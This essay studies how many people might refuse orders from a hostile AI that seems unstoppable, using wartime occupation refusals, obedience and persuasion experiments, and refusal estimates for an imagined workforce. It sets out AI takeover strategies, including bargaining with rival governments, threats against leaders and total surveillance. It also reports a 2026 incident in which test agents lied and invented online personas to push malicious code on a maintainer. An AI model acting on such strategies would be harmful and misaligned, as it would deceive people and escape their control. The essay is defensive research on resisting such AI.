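Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term consequences of AI, discussed this bargaining in more detail in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He suggested that an AI could approach countries that had fallen behind, such as North Korea, Russia or China, and offer them technology in return for workers and equipment. It could also threaten to kill a leader, or a large part of a population, and spare those who gave in. Patel doubted that any government would be stupid enough to accept. Shulman answered that each government would fear that another might accept first. He added that the AI would need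 few resources to treat those who cooperated well, so its promise to do so could be credible.

Shulman's historical example is the Spanish conquest of Mexico. The conquistadors were few, and most of the people who overthrew the Aztec empire were locals who already resented it. The Spanish later subjugated these allies too. The case shows that an outsider can win largely by exploiting existing local conflicts, though the Spanish were human, and the locals could at least partly understand their ambitions.

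*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) repeats the argument more briefly, suggesting that an AI could persuade people to leave it switched on, or could look for bargaining leverage. It also quotes Rose Hadshar's 2023 conclusion that nobody can be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI is a large existential threat or that it is no threat at all. What follows therefore assumes a danger that may never arise.

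### Why threatened people might not unite

*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) presents a mathematical model of why people under a common threat fail to join forces. The threat in the model is to jobs, and the opponent is a movement of companies and people who want AI to replace human workers. In 2022 many digital artists decided to wait and see because image generators were not yet good enough to replace them. A year later the generators were taking their income, and people in other professions gave them little help.

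In the model, the people's side consists of *m* parts and the AI side of *n* parts. They fight one battle at a time, and each victory moves the front line by one part, until one side has nothing left. If the AI side is *s* times as strong overall, the people's side wins any one battle with probability 1/(1 + *x*), where *x* = *sm*/*n*. Its chance of winning the whole conflict is

*q* = (1 − *x*^*m*) / (1 − *x*^(*m* + *n*)),

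or *m*/(*m* + *n*) when *x* is exactly 1. Members can unite the movement if each of them pays a cost. A self-interested member pays only if the value of victory, multiplied by the improvement in *q*, is greater than that cost.

The table applies these formulas to an AI side of ten parts and a people's side that is either united or split in two.

| How many times stronger the AI side seems | Chance of winning if united | Chance if split in two | Uniting pays if victory is worth more than |
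|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 17% | 3 times the cost |
| 10 | 9% | 0.07% | 11 times the cost |
| 20 | 0.05% | Under 0.0001% | About 2,050 times the cost |

Park and Tegmark call people *defeatist* if they overestimate the other side's strength so much that uniting seems pointless. If the opponent is ten times stronger but someone thinks it is 20 times stronger, they will make sacrifices for unity only if they value victory about 185 times as much as they would need to with a correct estimate. Colijn's 1940 pamphlet could have made its Dutch readers defeatist. *Collaborationist* people expect to gain from the other side's victory and would reject unity even if it required no sacrifice. Others wait because they care little about the future, underestimate how much defeat would harm them, or think the opponent is too weak to worry about.

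The model describes the people who waited in 1940 better than those who acted. Nobody in it acts from honour or faith, so it cannot explain Edmond Michelet's leaflets. It also assumes that the penalty for joining is the same whoever wins, whereas in occupied Europe the winner would decide whom to punish. Park and Tegmark let any single member block unity, which makes unity harder to achieve than it sometimes is. Norway's teachers won although about one in five did not openly refuse. Park and Tegmark support the theory with historical cases and remarks by AI company leaders that fit it, and they call this evidence preliminary.

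### An enemy people could see

Parisians in 1940 could recognise a German soldier. Agnès Humbert lost her doubts about helping British bombers when she saw three Frenchmen carrying the luggage of two German soldiers. People facing a hostile AI might never see such a clear sign. Shulman describes a period in which people receive happy reports and believe that AI is ending diseases and strengthening their country. Karnofsky thinks the scale of the threat could remain ambiguous even after AIs have begun to gather resources openly and behave unethically.

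Vichy is the closest parallel to a hostile AI that takes power through a human leader. Germany's demands reached the south of France through a French government, and Captain Frenay spent his first year of resistance defending that government's leader, Marshal Pétain. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers a head of state or company chief who uses AI to seize power. It adds that if the AI were secretly misaligned, the coup might succeed until the AI took power from the human leaders. Citizens of that country would think they were deciding whether to obey a president. Many would obey out of the patriotism and respect for lawful authority that kept Admiral Godfroy loyal to Pétain.

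An AI that issued threats in its own name would be much easier to recognise as hostile. Terboven's openly unlawful decree of September 1940 made the threat easier to recognise in Norway.

### A nation or a faith to be loyal to

An AI would have no compatriots or kin to appeal to, whereas the Flemish nationalists who filled Belgian town halls could hope that German rule would serve their own people. It would probably also offend most religious believers, since few creeds would accept a machine with authority over human beings. If an AI tried to control how children grew up, priests could use the Norwegian bishops' argument about the God-given bond between parents and children against it, almost unchanged.

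These loyalties could also divide people. Shulman's scenario, in which the AI makes offers to governments, relies on national rivalry. A patriot in a country losing the AI race might see the offer as a chance to recover, much as some members of parliament who voted for Pétain expected him to secure France a place in the new Europe. Religious believers could disagree too, as the Catholics of Lyon did over Vichy.

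Loyalty to humanity would give people a reason to refuse even if they expected to lose. It is unclear how many people feel it strongly enough to risk their lives. Humanity also has no government in exile, so people loyal to it would have nobody like de Gaulle to report to.

### Friends abroad and private places to meet

De Gaulle's forecast of June 1940 and, in Haakon Holmboe's view, the success of Norway's teachers both depended on someone outside who was still fighting. If an AI controlled every government, no outside government would be left to fight it. Other AI systems might still serve people, but Shulman's scenario assumes that all of them have turned against humans. Karnofsky argues that spreading AI among many companies and countries would not create a protective balance of power if the systems were willing to cooperate against humans.

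We can't assume that AIs would cooperate with one another, because those with different goals might compete. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models rival AIs that each want to take what people produce. If people can move from one AI to another, each has a reason to take less, because heavy theft drives people away. But no AI in this model gives any weight to human welfare, so a rival would still steal from people, though less, and would not be an ally to them as Britain was to the resisters.

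The comparison with 1940 works best for a partial takeover, in which an AI dominates some countries while others hold out. After a complete takeover, people would need reasons to resist that did not depend on rescue, such as Pastor Trocmé's duty to refuse whatever the Gospel forbade.

Patel also objected to Shulman that the Taliban and the Vietcong had beaten a far better-armed opponent. Shulman replied that American forces could destroy any fixed position but could not easily suppress local, person-to-person violence within the legal and ethical limits they worked under. He thinks an AI would be overwhelmingly strong at suppressing it. Billions of smartphones already carry cameras and microphones, and AI could supply the labour to follow each person's activity. He concluded that "Insurgency is not the way to avoid an AI takeover" and that people would have to prevent a takeover much earlier.

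The early resisters relied on their enemies overlooking things, such as Humbert's file under the stair carpet or the Norwegian teachers' text in a matchbox. Total surveillance would make such hiding places nearly useless. It would also stop people from giving the small signs that show others they disagree. But Shulman is describing an AI that already controls territory. Before that, people could meet and organise about as freely as they do now.

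### A conqueror who still needed people

Quisling could not replace Norway's teachers when they refused to join his union. Davidson and colleagues argue that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, which spreads power through society, and that advanced AI could end this dependence. Strikes and civil disobedience might then have little effect. They were writing about human rulers, but an AI ruling for itself would be at least as free to replace people. They estimate that if AI becomes as efficient as the human brain, a company could run between one million and ten billion AI workers by 2030. The range is wide because nobody knows how much computation a brain performs.

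Their argument requires AI far more capable than any that existed in 2025, including robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual workers. Without such robots, an AI would still need people to do physical work. Karnofsky's AIs need human allies to rent buildings and servers. Shulman observes that mass killing would deprive an AI of workers who could build its robots, and that computer chips currently depend on huge supply chains. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, came to a similar view when it studied how AI might cause human extinction. According to The Sociable, RAND's study found that an AI would need, among other things, to survive without human maintainers and to persuade or deceive people into helping it. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a RAND scientist argued that extinction would be harder to cause than science fiction suggests.

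Refusal would therefore be most effective early on, when people might not yet realise they had an enemy. In occupied Europe, opportunities to resist mostly grew with time, as Germany began to lose and the danger became obvious to everyone.

The effect of a given refusal rate would also depend on how many people an AI needed. Quisling needed most of the teachers, so he lost when about four in five refused. An AI that needed 10,000 helpers could ask a million people and succeed even if 99 per cent said no. Shulman points out that the more an AI could strengthen its allies, the fewer of them it would need. Refusal by a small group with rare skills, such as the engineers who run chip factories, might then matter more than a general strike.

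### Why would anyone side with it?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* about the dangers of superintelligence, think a victorious AI would have no use for human beings. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, a page in the book's online supplement, uses the example of chess, where a person working with a computer plays worse than the computer alone. Another page, *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, gives the example of horses, whose number fell by more than 80 per cent from its peak around 1910. Some farms still needed them, but the horses that remain are alive because people like them.

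People who expected an AI to kill everyone would have much less reason to side with it. Their position would be closer to that of the Poles, who often could not survive by keeping quiet, than to that of the French or the Dutch. In the formula, the cost of resisting falls, because an obedient person would also die. But fear could still make people obey. Shulman suggests that many people would accept a promise that might be true rather than certain death today.

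Thompson, an economist, disputes the claim that a powerful and indifferent AI would destroy humanity. A patient AI with no rivals would profit from people's future work, so it would take some of what they made and leave them enough to keep producing. An AI with no long-term stake in humanity could steal only what already existed. People who expected to lose everything above subsistence would produce only that much, and the AI would have to pay them in advance to get more. Each person would have their own reason to stop, so this kind of refusal would need no organisers or secret meetings.

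Thompson's conclusion depends on human output being worth something to the AI, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny. In 1940 Germany needed French factories and Norwegian schools. If machines could do all that work more cheaply, people would have nothing of value to withhold. Even if Thompson is right, the AI would have a reason to spare productive people in general, so no one would have a special reason to help it win.

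An AI would still find some helpers. Many would want only money, like the factory owners who accepted German contracts, and some might not know whom they were working for. Others would help because they had a grievance against their own government. The people who joined the Spanish against the Aztecs did not have to like Spain, and an AI could likewise look for people who hate their government more than they fear the AI.

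Some people would side with a hostile AI out of belief. Richard Sutton, an AI researcher who has won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, compared creating AI to having children and said that nothing about humankind was sacred, in an interview reported in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*. In a passage quoted by Park and Tegmark, he said that people should embrace and prepare for AI succeeding humanity. Someone who shared his view might see nothing wrong with helping an AI seize power, though Sutton was not offering to do so. A 2023 British government paper listed "AI sympathizers" among the people who might deliberately set an AI free, according to Gizmodo's *Advanced AI Could Try to Undermine Human Control*.

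Jan Kulveit's essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that an ideology presenting humanity's replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable could spread because it would relieve the pain of thinking about the dangers of AI. This resembles the experiment in which students warmed to a large rise in fees when they thought it likely, though wanting to be replaced by machines is a far bigger step. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) suggests that AI systems could win public support by taking on human traits and encouraging emotional attachment, whereas no occupier in 1940 could befriend millions of people individually. Shulman is more doubtful about persuasion. He says it is not a "magic weapon" because people resist it strongly, though it might make the difference alongside threats and rewards.

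## How many people might refuse an AI that looked unstoppable?

No study has measured how many people would refuse orders from an AI that seemed certain to win. Such a study would be hard to run, because researchers would have to convince people that a machine was taking over and that disobeying it was dangerous. In the closest experiments, a machine gives orders or advice to volunteers who can leave at any time. The people who refused in 1940–42 faced real risks, and we can apply their refusal rates to an imagined workforce, but the resulting estimates vary enormously.

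### Orders from a robot and a chatbot

In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram recruited people for what he told them was a study of learning. Whenever a man in another room gave a wrong answer, they were told to press a button they believed would give him an electric shock, and the shocks grew stronger. The man was an actor. The Psychologist reports that in one version 26 of the 40 participants went on to the highest level, two steps past a button labelled "Danger: severe shock". The other 14, or 35 per cent, refused at some point.

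Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023), in *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, gave the experimenter's job to a robot. Twenty people took orders from the robot and 20 from a professor. Researchers may now use only the first ten shock buttons, up to 150 volts, and in each group 18 people pressed all ten. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, the two who refused the robot both stopped at the eighth button, and the two who refused the professor stopped at the seventh and the ninth.

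The refusal rate was 10 per cent, against Milgram's 35, but his participants had many more buttons to press and so more chances to stop. An earlier Polish study with a human experimenter and the same button limit also found that 90 per cent obeyed, so the robot probably made little difference. Only 20 people took part, and two refusals among them are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1 and 32 per cent.

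The volunteers had also come to a university, which they presumably trusted not to let anyone get badly hurt. They had no reason to think the robot had aims of its own. People might stop much sooner if they thought a machine was hostile, unless it gave its orders through an institution they still trusted.

*AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026) reports a larger experiment on obedience to a pointless rule. Each of 977 American adults saw 20 ten-cent coins on a screen. One coin vanished every second until the participant pressed a stop button and kept the rest. The rule was to wait until a minus sign turned into a plus, which took 12 seconds, so obeying cost $1.20 out of a possible $2. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it hurt no one. Some participants learned that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and others learned that another member of the online panel had.

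In the experiment, 64.3 per cent of people followed ChatGPT's rule and 63.9 per cent followed the person's rule. If the two groups were about equal in size, the real difference could be up to six points either way, but it is unlikely to be large. The 36 per cent who disobeyed are weak evidence about resistance, because people earned money by breaking the rule. The experiment is better evidence about obedience, since nearly two-thirds of people gave up money to follow a rule with no reason behind it, whether it came from a chatbot or a person.

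Suri and colleagues also cite a study of trust by Livingston and others, in which people could hand some of their money to ChatGPT. They handed over 54 per cent on average. When they learned that the chatbot had instructions to act selfishly, they still handed over 41 per cent, about a quarter less.

### Advice to cheat

An AI that wanted helpers would sometimes have to ask them to do wrong. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) gave people advice before a task in which they could gain by lying. Advice to be dishonest made people lie more, whether an AI or a person had written it, while advice to be honest did not make them more honest. Telling some participants whether the advice came from an AI or a person made no difference. Laws that require AI systems to identify themselves might therefore do little to make people refuse bad advice.

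*When Humans Obey AI*, a preprint covering six studies and 972 people, describes a ten-item questionnaire that measures how far a person sees AI as a legitimate authority and defers to it. In the last study, a chatbot running on GPT-4o acted as the experimenter and told participants to cheat at dice. People who scored higher on the questionnaire cheated more. High scorers also tended to be less open and less agreeable, and to think less critically when they used AI. These results help explain who might comply, but the preprint's summary gives no overall cheating rate from which to estimate how many people would.

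Employees follow unethical instructions more readily from human supervisors than from AI ones, according to a 2024 article by Lanz, Briker and Gerpott listed in *Unraveling Human-AI Teaming* (2025), a review of research on people working with AI. A doctoral graduate at Georgia Tech found that the more human an AI agent seemed, the less likely people were to follow it. This seems to conflict with Suri and colleagues' finding that people who felt closer to whoever had set the rule, human or chatbot, were more willing to obey if they thought others would. None of these experiments suggests that most people would refuse an order simply because a machine had given it.

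### Talking people round

An AI could also try to persuade people before they refused. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 written conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes and then rated it again. The human persuaders included ordinary survey workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

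The AI systems were more persuasive than every human group. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved them another 4.6 points. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers, whose firm had collected for the charity for seven years, raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by 21 pence.

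The AI systems won mainly by supplying more material. They replied at once with 294 words on average, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and people could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were inaccurate.

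In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with 2,782 of the participants, typically ten months after their conversations. The AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had almost disappeared, and so had the extra generosity towards the charity.

An AI that needed one signature could get it before the effect of its persuasion wore off. To keep people working for it for years, it would have to keep talking to them, which would take it very little effort. But people in the persuasion experiments gave up almost nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and they heard from only one persuader at a time. Workers under pressure would also hear from friends, families and priests. Expecting the AI to win might make some people more willing to cooperate, since experiments suggest that people warm to outcomes they think are likely.

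### What people did in July 2026

On 28 July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that some of the AI agents it was testing had been acting against real people. Agents are AI systems that work through many-step tasks by themselves. The testers had deliberately given these agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's model Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent offered malicious code to a public software project and invented people online to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

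NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student*, a Reuters report, identifies the man who found the hidden malware as Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas who was improving his CV after more than 20 failed internship applications. When he posted a warning, the agent replied that the code was harmless, then posted again as "Lena Brandt", supposedly an engineer in Germany, to support that claim. Demir said the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He checked with Claude, a chatbot made by the same company as the agent's model, and did not back down. The project's creator then rejected the code on security grounds.

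Demir thought he was arguing with a human hacker, and the worst he risked was embarrassment. Turning down suspicious code is also part of a maintainer's ordinary work, and nobody involved believed the other side would win. We know about the case because people saw through the attempt, so it gives no refusal rate. Its most useful detail is that one person objected in public first, and then the person with the power to refuse agreed with him. AISI warned that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the agents, and only narrowly.

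On the same day, staff at the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,134 signatures at its launch (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and soon passed 1,200.

Signing the letter carried very little risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among the signatories, and both companies welcomed the letter, according to Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. An employee who signed was mostly agreeing with management, whereas Amsterdam's office staff in 1941 had to strike against their managers' wishes. The signatories also didn't refuse to do anything.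 They asked for the ability to slow down, not for a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Even so, Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, and he signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking.

The letter is better evidence of how people coordinate. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at another company, wrote that it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. Norway's teachers had needed the same assurance about one another. If AI staff ever had to refuse an order together, they would have a list of colleagues who had already expressed concern, although a hostile AI could read it too.

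### Three guesses for a workforce of 3,000

Imagine that an AI has taken control of a data-centre company with 3,000 employees. Most people expect the AI to win, and each employee must sign a promise to carry out its orders. One way to guess how many would refuse is to look at a *reference class*, a set of past cases similar enough to base an estimate on. The refusals of 1940–42 suggest three such classes.

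In the first class, each person answers alone and expects to be punished for refusing. The French judges' oath is the clearest example. In the second, each person still decides individually but has a way out. French soldiers in British camps, for example, could join de Gaulle. In the third, people refuse together on the same day. The table converts the historical rates into numbers of employees, using a low, middle and high case from each class.

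| Reference class | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone and costly | 0 or 1 (Dutch officials) | 1 (all French judges) | 14 (Paul Didier's court) |
| Individual, with a way out | 75 (French residents in Britain) | 120 (French soldiers in Britain) | 480 (the same soldiers, highest estimate) |
| Organised and simultaneous | 220 (Amsterdam office staff) | 1,180 (Amsterdam workmen) | 2,790 (Norwegian priests) |

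Some cases fit the classes badly. The French members of parliament could have acted together but mostly had no chance to organise. At their rate of 12 per cent, about 370 employees would refuse, and at the Foreign Legion's rate of 56 per cent, 1,670 would. Employees who believed that the AI would eventually kill them anyway might behave more like the legionnaires, many of whom had no safe home to return to, than like the other French soldiers.

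The robot experiment falls in the second class, because its volunteers could walk out. At its refusal rate of 10 per cent, 300 employees would refuse, which is between the middle and high figures in the table. This is only slight reassurance that the historical numbers are not absurd for orders from a machine, because the experiment had just 20 volunteers and its result is also consistent with any number from about 40 to 950.

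If the AI looked unstoppable, the highest figures in the third row are probably too optimistic, because the Norwegian refusals came after the United States had entered the war. The best organised refusal with a known rate from before then is the Amsterdam strike of February 1941, so 1,180 is a better upper figure for a workforce that expected to lose. Larger refusals may have gone uncounted in 1940 and 1941.

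Many of those who refused on the first day might also give in soon afterwards. Of the about 180 Utrecht policemen who objected to arresting Jews, only 15 held out. If 1,180 employees refused and the same proportion held out, about 100 would be left. But fewer than one in 20 of the Norwegian teachers at Jørstadmoen gave in, and at that rate more than 1,120 employees would still be refusing.

### Why not a single forecast?

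A forecaster could give each class a probability and take an average. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the employees would face the choice alone, a 30 per cent chance that they would have a way out and a 10 per cent chance that they would be organised. With the middle figures in the table, the average is about 155 refusals, three-quarters of which come from the organised case. If the chance that they would be organised is 20 per cent and the chance that they would face the choice alone is 50 per cent, the average rises to about 270. Nobody has a good basis for choosing between those two sets of probabilities, so an average would look much more precise than it is.

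The range is also wide because the classes differ in the situation people faced, and we do not know what situation an AI would create. The same employees could produce one refusal or a thousand. Knowing whether they could talk privately before the deadline would narrow the range more than knowing more about their courage or politics. It would be most useful to know whether a union, a professional body or even a group of friends had already agreed on what its members would not do, as Norway's teachers had. If the AI could read every message, as it might, the first class would become much more likely.

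The number of refusals would also depend on what the AI asked for. Employees might sign a vague promise with few qualms and then balk at an order that plainly harmed someone. The penalty for refusing would matter too, as would having somewhere safe to go, such as a country the AI did not control. Employees would also have to realise that an AI was behind the demand, which Demir did not. If the order came from their usual manager on the usual letterhead, most of them might never think of refusing it.

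Experiments could settle some of this. Suri and colleagues asked participants what they expected others to do and how much their own obedience depended on it. This comes close to measuring people's thresholds before they act, which studies of the 1940s can almost never do. Researchers could repeat the coins task with a rule that harmed a third person, pay participants to obey it, and tell some of them that the AI would get its way whatever they did. Comparing the refusal rates of those participants and the rest would give a first measurement of how much an apparently certain outcome reduces refusal.

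Such an experiment would still leave out fear, since no ethics committee would let researchers threaten people with prison. A survey could describe the threat, but it would only record what people say they would do.
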